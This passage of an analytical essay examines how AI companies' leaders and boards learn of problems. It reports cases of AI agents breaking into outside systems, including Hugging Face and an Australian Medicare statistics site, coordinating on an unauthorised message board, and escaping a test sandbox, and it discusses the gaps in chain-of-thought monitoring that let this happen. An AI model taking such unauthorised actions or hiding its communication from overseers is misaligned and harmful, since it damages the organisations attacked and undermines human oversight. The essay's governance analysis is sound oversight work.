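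The delay may also have made the behaviour worse, because the model probably got more practice in the weeks after 26 May. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had produced this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. In May, the team had seen one agent on the board. METR and Redwood Research later identified 1,200 agents that had communicated on it, 700 of which took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

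Even the alarm of 19 July was partly luck. It was triggered by agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen passwords and similar credentials and realised they might be investigating the same incident. Forlini points out that OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted even the researchers running the test.

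OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner if it had acted on some of the early signs. It had ample time to act on the May observation, which came 46 days before the first theft of Hugging Face's data. But it was running millions of training and test attempts, whereas investigators later had the advantage of knowing which server to examine.

This evidence does not show what Altman knew. OpenAI's report mentions leaders responsible for incident response, but it first mentions executives after the point when the company had understood the scale of the attack. He might have heard about the server failure on 5 July, or he might have heard nothing until 19 July. There is direct testimony about him in a second case from the same summer.

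### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare site, it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

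OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only in August, when it was reviewing old logs because of the Hugging Face attack, The Straits Times reported. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

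The email came 83 days after the breach, measured in one time zone. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the breach, so faster internal reporting could not have helped during that time. The security team knew about it for at least the last 29 days.

Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, during those 29 days. The security team had made its record about three weeks earlier. Marles has said that Altman did not mention the breach. At the parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

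If Kwon is right, this is an unusually clear case of an AI company's chief executive not knowing a specific fact that people at the company had written down. But Kwon was defending his employer, and his answer spares Altman the worse charge that he knew and kept quiet in front of a minister. Still, the answer is more believable because it was embarrassing and because misleading a parliamentary inquiry would be a serious risk. The emails and messages released by the Australian government can't settle what Altman had read, though OpenAI's own messages could.

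Kwon said OpenAI gave notice late partly because it had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and so had looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

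The second reason may also explain why Altman did not know. The breach was minor by technical standards. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", and the data was not sensitive. A security team that ranks incidents by the damage to data would have little reason to report this one to the chief executive. But it was a break-in at a foreign government's health system, which mattered a great deal because Altman was about to meet that government. The people who prepared him for the meeting could have asked every team about recent problems involving Australia, but it isn't known whether they did.

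The Australian government was also slow to inform its leaders. Services Australia did not notice the email for nearly 36 hours. Its security staff then had to verify the weakness, which they did on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Each step was reasonable, and nobody seems to have hidden anything. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that, without the email, the breach "might not have been discovered".

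OpenAI now promises to notify those affected even when it has only partial information. Shortly before the hearing, another of its agents hacked a system in New South Wales, and the company told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC.

### Warnings that executives received

Two OpenAI employees emailed the company's top executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, Frenkel and colleagues reported on 29 September. This warning did reach the executives, who answered by citing the release schedule.

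OpenAI's later findings support the employees, who had warned about much the same gap in monitoring that the company later set out to close. Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents that its staff used, rather than on research work such as tests. It has since extended the monitoring to training and tests of its leading models. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

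Monitoring alone might still not have prevented the attack. The June alert also reached staff in time, and they let the test continue. The estimate describes a system that OpenAI deployed after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and an earlier version might have missed it.

Unlike in the message board case, the executives here made a choice. They knew that people close to the tests thought the monitoring was too weak, and they put the schedule first, though they could not know that an attack would follow. How bad this choice was depends on facts that aren't public, such as how specific the emails were and how many other teams were predicting disaster at the time. It is also unclear whether Altman received the emails. He reportedly had little to do with security, so a warning to "top executives" may have reached only the people who ran security.

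An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. He did not deny the exchange with the two employees in the statement as Frenkel and colleagues quote it.

Pusateri also said that OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws reported by independent researchers, but two groups of researchers remember it differently. The security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. Its researchers recall that OpenAI first objected to their approach, and that OpenAI's security chief, Stuckey, said it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

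Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, submitted a report through OpenAI's official programme for outside researchers, where it languished. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. If this is typical, OpenAI's leaders hear disproportionately from people who already know someone there, and a stranger with an equally serious finding may wait much longer.

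Executives sometimes act on such concerns. On 28 September, the day before the Times published its story, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. These concerns may have been stronger than the earlier ones, or two months of public anger over Hugging Face may have changed the leaders' minds about the consequences of ignoring such warnings.

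In another case, executives allegedly knew about an incident and tried to keep it quiet. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks about the agents that targeted a German wiki, and that executives had pressed them not to talk about it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Fortune describes it, did not cover what executives did. The company also did not say in its public statement on the wiki when it had learned of the agents' activity, so outsiders cannot tell how long the news took to reach its leaders.

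### How Anthropic, Google and Meta found their incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover the first break-ins by its own models. Anthropic began reading old test transcripts on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and suspended all its cyber tests the same day when it saw signs of internet access, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest break-in dating from April.

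The tests had run in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Each company may have assumed that the other had closed it. Similarly, two organisations each knew only part of the danger at the Hixon level crossing.

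Reading transcripts at random was unlikely to reveal the break-ins. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that the incidents involved only six of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). A reviewer would have had to read about 15,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have an even chance of finding one of the six.

The intervals below run from the event itself, so the one for Hugging Face starts with the break-in on 11 July rather than with the first warning in May:

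| Incident | How the company found out | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | An alarm about other activity, then a comparison of stolen credentials | 9 days | Told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day |
| OpenAI, Medicare | A review of old logs after the Hugging Face attack | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | A review of old logs after OpenAI's disclosure | About 12 to 17 weeks | A week at most |

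Anthropic took the longest to discover its incident but disclosed it quickly once it had. Assuming nobody had noticed the break-in, its leaders could have asked every employee in May whether anything was wrong, and all of them could have honestly said no. OpenAI's leaders might have found the team that had seen the message board by asking their own staff the same question.

That assumption about Anthropic may be wrong, and OpenAI may look worse partly because it has published what its staff saw. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. An investigator would need that kind of access to find out whether anyone noticed something in April but did not report it outside their team.

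Anthropic's own review did not find every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, over a thousand times as many as in July, and had found no breach of an Australian government system. He added that Anthropic would report any such breach within days, though OpenAI's 29 days suggest that this promise may be hard to keep.

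Far less is known about Google and Meta. Sabin reports that Meta disclosed a similar hack in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but does not date the hack. Frenkel and colleagues also name Google, and write that the companies' models had attacked other systems without their knowledge. Neither account gives the dates needed to calculate how long Google or Meta took to notice, or indicates whether an employee had noticed anything earlier. Both companies disclosed their cases after OpenAI did, so they may also have looked for such attacks only after a competitor gave them a reason to.

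## What boards are told, and leaders who say they did not know

When Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister after the Medicare breach, he apparently did not know something that his staff knew. Directors, however, usually know less than the chief executive. They meet only a few times a year, and most have other jobs. OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 is the best-documented case of this at an AI company, because directors and executives, including Altman, later testified about it under oath.

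### Three features of GPT-4

In December 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which was not yet on sale. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had approved only one. The other two let customers train the model further for their own tasks and deployed it as a personal assistant. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which is based on reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

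Altman may have known that two approvals were missing, repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken an encouraging conversation for a decision. Nobody has published a document that shows what he had heard before the meeting, so the public evidence fits all three explanations. The panel's own habits could have added to the confusion. Toner testified at the later trial that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026).

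Toner caught the error because she asked for something whose existence she could check. If she had asked whether Altman was comfortable with the model's safety, he could have honestly answered yes.

As another director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing the required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduces.

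A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared the model to skip the panel. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who wrote back that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI has since called the matter minor.

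### What former directors testified

Most of this testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. He accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Toner testified that she had found out about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she said directors were routinely not told about major developments.

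Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. McCauley told the court that the non-profit board was there to oversee the business beneath it, and that its "primary way to do that was being called into question", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She also said the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, Piedmont Exedra reported.

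The directors learned of these matters by different routes:

| Matter | What the board lacked | How it came out | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features | News that approvals were missing | Toner asked for documents | Altman seems to have given no detailed public answer |
| Test in India | Any mention of it | An employee spoke to McCauley | Altman seems to have given no detailed public answer |
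| ChatGPT launch | Advance notice | Toner saw it on Twitter | Two later directors wrote that it used a model already available for more than eight months |
| OpenAI's investment fund | News that Altman personally owned it | A director overheard a conversation at a dinner party, according to Hagey | Altman described the ownership as temporary and for tax reasons |

Altman disclosed none of the four in a briefing. They are weaker evidence against him than they may seem, because nobody keeps a list of what he did tell the board promptly. The reply about ChatGPT is also somewhat convincing. OpenAI released it as a research preview and did not expect it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, so a chief executive could sincerely have thought it too minor to mention to the board. But if directors rely on him to decide what is important, his misjudgements will leave them uninformed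 even when he is honest.

Murati was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, although McCauley had not said this. Directors can discover such a false statement by comparing notes, so they are easier to mislead if they rarely talk without the chief executive present.

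### How much the accounts prove

Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always give "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for each problem, and that after years of this the four directors who fired him could no longer believe him (Fortune, 2024). The former directors' case therefore rests on a pattern, which they could have misjudged, rather than on any one incident.

Suppose a chief executive makes 1,000 factual statements a year to directors and senior colleagues and gets 1% of them wrong through haste. Those ten false statements could fill an alarming memo, even though he is fairly careful. But honest mistakes should sometimes make the speaker look worse. If each mistake were equally likely to make him look better or worse, the chance that all ten would make him look better would be about 1 in 1,000. However, a colleague building a case for dismissal has no reason to record mistakes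 that made the executive look worse, so a list of ten favourable ones may show only how the colleague chose them.

In autumn 2023 Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In a 2025 deposition he acknowledged that most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati. He had not asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model eventually went through the safety panel. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His memo is therefore not independent evidence for Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, although Kwon's written reply separately supports her.

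Some witnesses also had a stake in the outcome. Zilis has children with Musk, Murati left to found a competing company, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute. Sutskever also runs a competing company, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to protect it.

### Altman's answer and the outside review

When Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman said he did not agree with the accusations. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also called it an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification beyond claiming he had not been forthcoming.

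OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most employees threatened to leave. Even witnesses against him criticised how the board acted. Murati testified that it had not followed a process people could trust, and Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, had led the old board to dismiss Altman. It found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

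The first of these findings is compatible with what the former directors say. Toner had told The Wall Street Journal that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). But trust and safety are hard to separate when the disputed statement concerns a safety approval. WilmerHale also judged that the old board's announcement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately gave the board's reasons. That means the directors believed the accusation, but it doesn't settle whether the accusation was true. The summary does not mention GPT-4's features, the test in India or the launch of ChatGPT.

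WilmerHale produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Altman has said he believed all the directors who joined after his return received oral briefings on the review. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". If that person is right, some of the directors who now oversee Altman never heard the investigators' full findings on his dealings with their predecessors.

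The trial also did not resolve whether Altman had misled his board, which was never the main legal issue. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits.

### The exit agreements

In the boardroom cases, critics accuse Altman of withholding what he knew. In May 2024 he was instead accused of knowing about something he publicly denied knowing about.

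OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so thezvi calls such terms "self-hiding". Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares of future profits they had already earned. For many people, this equity was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

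Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later Piper published details from the company's documents. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled employees' equity. Several passages in them gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed the letters telling departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Kwon said that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay. OpenAI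 soon dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

### Telling ignorance from denial

An outsider can't observe what a leader knew, but some kinds of evidence narrow the possibilities:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What is public about the exit agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The leader had the document and took responsibility for it | Altman signed the papers that created the power, while others signed the letters that used it |
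| Meeting records | People discussed the matter in front of the leader | None |
| Who was copied | The fact reached the leader's inbox on a given day | Emails between departing employees and staff, with no sign that Altman received them |
| A question asked and then dropped | The leader suspected something and chose not to pursue it | Departing employees objected, but nobody has shown that an objection reached Altman |

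Altman's signature does not prove that he lied, although many people treated it as proof. The company needed its chief executive's signature whether or not he had read the equity clauses. If one chief executive in five reads such clauses before signing, the signature leaves a 20% chance that Altman had read them. A handwritten change to one of the clauses would be far stronger evidence, because he would have had to read the clause to change it.

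It also matters whether "this" in Altman's post meant OpenAI's power to cancel equity or staff threatening to use that power to make people sign. He could have known about the power without knowing about the threats, because companies often give themselves broad powers that they never expect to use. The documents are strong evidence against a claim that he had no way of knowing about the power, but much weaker evidence against a claim that he didn't know about the threats.

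Being copied on a message proves little more about what someone knew than a signature does, as Volkswagen's dispute over the memo in Winterkorn's weekend mail shows. The strongest evidence is usually a question that someone asked and then dropped. If an executive writes, "Are we really telling people they'll lose their equity?" and then moves the conversation to the telephone, she can no longer say that the idea had never occurred to her. No such message from Altman has come to light, and it remains plausible but unproven that he did not know. He did accept that he should have known, and a departing employee with a week to decide faced the same threat whether or not he knew.

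### Why a leader may prefer not to know

Researchers use the term strategic ignorance for avoiding information because not having it is useful. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version of the experiment, each participant could either take $6 and give an anonymous stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. Of 19 participants, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

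In another version the participant still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a computer had randomly decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. The participant could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. Of 32 participants, 14 (44%) did not click. For 16 participants, the stranger's payments were the same as in the basic version, and only six of them (38%) chose the fair option.

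The fair choice became about half as common, although anyone who wanted to be fair needed only one click. Many people who would not knowingly take a dollar at a stranger's expense were willing to take it without checking whether the stranger would lose out. The samples are small, but in 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined data from more than 6,000 participants in such experiments. They found that 40% avoided the information and that generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

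Ignorance also reduces blame. In a later experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Weber, observers punished decision-makers who had remained ignorant less than those who had knowingly caused an unfair result.

A chief executive has larger sums at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, which a free test would reveal. Fixing the flaw would delay the release at a cost of $50 million. If nobody fixes it, there is a 20% chance that it does $500 million of damage to other people. A court would make the company pay for all the damage if its leaders knew about the flaw, but only $100 million if they didn't.

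If the chief executive orders the test and fixes any flaw, the expected cost to the company is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. If she doesn't order it, the expected cost is 10% × 20% × $100 million, or $2 million. Skipping the test saves the company an expected $3 million but raises other people's expected losses, before any compensation, by $10 million. If the court treated a deliberate failure to test like knowledge of the flaw, skipping the test would have an expected cost to the company of $10 million, and she would order it.

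Leaders can benefit from vagueness in the same way, as OpenAI's leaders may have with the company's 20% compute pledge. Directors also have a motive not to find out, because a director who learns that the chief executive has misled the board must either confront him or accept it. The four directors who fired Altman nearly lost the company, and three of them then lost their seats.

None of this shows that any AI executive has deliberately avoided learning something. A chief executive can't hear everything, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she declined information to save time or to avoid knowing it. A leader is harder to excuse if she repeatedly declines information she could easily get on the same awkward subject.

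### The law pulls both ways

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make some effort to stay informed. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors break this duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports.

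Such claims rarely succeed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the same court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and managers had given it some favourable information while withholding much less favourable reports. OpenAI's former directors describe their own briefings in similar terms. In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled, in a case about McDonald's, that executives also have a duty of oversight.

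No Delaware court seems to have applied these rules to the dangers of an AI model. But if food safety is central to an ice-cream company, a court could easily decide that model safety is central to an AI developer. The position of OpenAI's directors in 2023 was less clear, because a non-profit has no shareholders to sue them and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcement.

The duty gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system, but other rules make it risky for them to know what the system reports. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. A director may therefore owe nothing for carelessly missing a danger, but may have to pay for reading about one and doing nothing. Directors may also rely in good faith on what executives tell them. If Toner had simply accepted Altman's statement about the three approvals,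 the law would probably have protected her. Instead, she asked for the paperwork and learned of a problem she then had to act on.

American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. But the rule applies only if a person believes a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so it does not cover an executive whose staff never give her cause for suspicion.

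The rules on evidence also affect what boards write down. The Blue Bell shareholders relied heavily on board minutes, which hardly mentioned food safety. Since March 2025, Delaware has mostly limited shareholders' inspections of company records before a lawsuit to formal papers, such as minutes and material prepared for the board, if the company keeps them. This makes messages like Kwon's reply to Murati much harder to get without a full lawsuit.

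## Ways of getting the facts to leaders and boards

Helen Toner discovered that two features of GPT-4 lacked approval by asking for the paperwork. A board can't count on having a director who asks, so companies, lawmakers and researchers have designed arrangements meant to deliver such facts anyway. These arrangements have to deal with four problems: nobody may have measured the fact, someone may have softened or withheld it, access rules may have kept anyone from seeing the whole of it, or leaders may know it and do nothing.

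### Reporting routes at three companies

The largest developers differ most in what they promise to show their boards:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compiles the results | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Staff, in a Capabilities Report | Not stated in its framework |
| Who can object | Colleagues who review the draft | The Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
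| What the board receives | The report, the internal criticism and the decision | Briefings from leadership on major releases | Not stated, though some Alphabet directors sit on an advisory council |

At Anthropic, colleagues check the draft Risk Report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The board later sees their comments, so executives who overrule an objection can't easily hide it. But a Risk Report comes out only every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis only if a model is significantly more capable or significantly riskier than earlier ones.

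Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and also receives complaints that the company has broken its policy. Staff can therefore send a complaint to an executive who does not report to that officer, and at least one director must be able to receive complaints about the officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company could not substantiate. This process helps when someone has broken a rule, but not in cases like that of the engineer who held back her twelve successes because she wanted to repeat the test, which broke no rule.

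Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change history (2026). Without such a request, an outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Most reports therefore don't require an outside review unless the trust requests one.

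OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. When they accept a risk, the company documents why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. A director with that document would know what to ask about six months later, but OpenAI doesn't promise to give it to the board. It does promise to present the board's Safety and Security Committee with material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, but directors depend on leadership's briefings for the test results.

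The one-paragraph governance section of Google's framework mentions clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures" without describing either. A member of the research group GovAI complained in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also lets an unnamed "governance function" skip the full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers. That may be sensible, but outsiders can't tell who decides that a fact need not be measured.

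Google reviews the launch of a model separately from the launches of products that use it, according to its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). If a danger arises only from how a product uses the model, the people who know the model's test results and the people who know the product may be in different meetings.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

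The median company scored 20% on risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the board oversees. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was wider than the gaps for identifying, analysing or treating risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, most developers could greatly improve what they promise their boards without new science.

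Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, which earned it 75%. Another criterion was whether a company has a system that combines risk data and reports it to senior management and the board. Without such a system, a board could receive many accurate test reports and still not know whether the company's overall risk was rising.

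The scores measure companies' documents rather than their practice. A large listed company such as Microsoft employs internal auditors whether or not its AI framework mentions them, and a company could earn a high score for a committee that never meets. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Low scores are still a problem for directors because it is easier to hold executives to a written promise than to an unwritten practice.

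Several of the documents have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports. Google added its governance section in April, but the section is only one paragraph and would probably add little to the company's score. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and announced in August that it would rewrite its older Preparedness Framework.

### What the law requires

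California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe their internal governance for implementing it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

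The law also requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Every month, the developer must update the employee who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. The monthly updates matter because many employees stay silent, believing that nobody will act.

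This is the most direct legal route from an AI company's staff to its board, but it is slow and narrow. Suppose a member of the team that saw OpenAI's message board on 26 May had used this route, and OpenAI shared reports once every 91 days. There would have been a 59% chance (54/91) that a sharing date fell in the 54 days before the alarm.

It is also doubtful that anyone would have reported the message board. The process covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an infrastructure engineer might not qualify. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Few people would think a note asking for a missing file posed such a risk. The law helps most when a manager has suppressed a clear warning,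 and hardly at all when the warning is ambiguous.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more concerned with who is responsible for what. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four tasks:

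| Task | Who can hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Managing the risk day to day | Executives whose own research or products create it |
| Supporting and monitoring those executives | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Checking that the whole system works | A head of internal audit or similar, supported by outside reviewers where appropriate |

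The rule for the monitoring executive addresses the product manager's bias in the cheap-talk model. An executive who isn't responsible for a launch has less reason to play down a risk, although she may hold the same equity as the product manager.

The code also expects companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing and information. It treats anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Such a survey would show a board how common it is for staff to keep concerns to themselves, which no individual report can. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

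OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which gives another group a legal reason to ask questions. But these directors may be further from the engineers than the main board is, and the company has not published what information they receive.

### Internal audit

*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), by GovAI researcher Jonas Schuett, argues that AI developers should adopt an arrangement that banks and many other large companies already use. Under this arrangement, the research and product teams manage the risks they create. Specialists, such as a safety committee, security staff and compliance lawyers, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board instead of to management.

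The auditors' independence matters because everyone else who informs the board ultimately works for the chief executive. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett added that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

An auditor who compared the computers' logs with the official evaluation report would find the engineer's unreported Monday test and ask about it. Staying silent would then be riskier for the engineer's manager than it is in Dye's model.

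But auditors can't check everything. Suppose a company produces 300 evaluation reports a year, 5% of them leave out a bad result, and auditors examine 30 chosen at random. The auditors have about a 79% chance of finding at least one omission, so they would probably discover that reports are unreliable. But they have only a 10% chance of examining any particular report, and they may get to it months after the release. Audits are therefore more useful for showing a board how far to trust its reports than for stopping a particular release.

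The American telecommunications company WorldCom shows both the value and the difficulty of internal audit. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, in accounts that its outside auditor had approved. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, but she took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee. The company soon admitted a fraud of $3.8 billion.

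Many banks had adopted the three lines before the financial crisis of 2008. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibility had become blurred, and the specialists who were supposed to challenge risky business often lacked the status to do so. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. An AI company would need auditors who understand elicitation, and it would have to keep them from leaving for better-paid research jobs.

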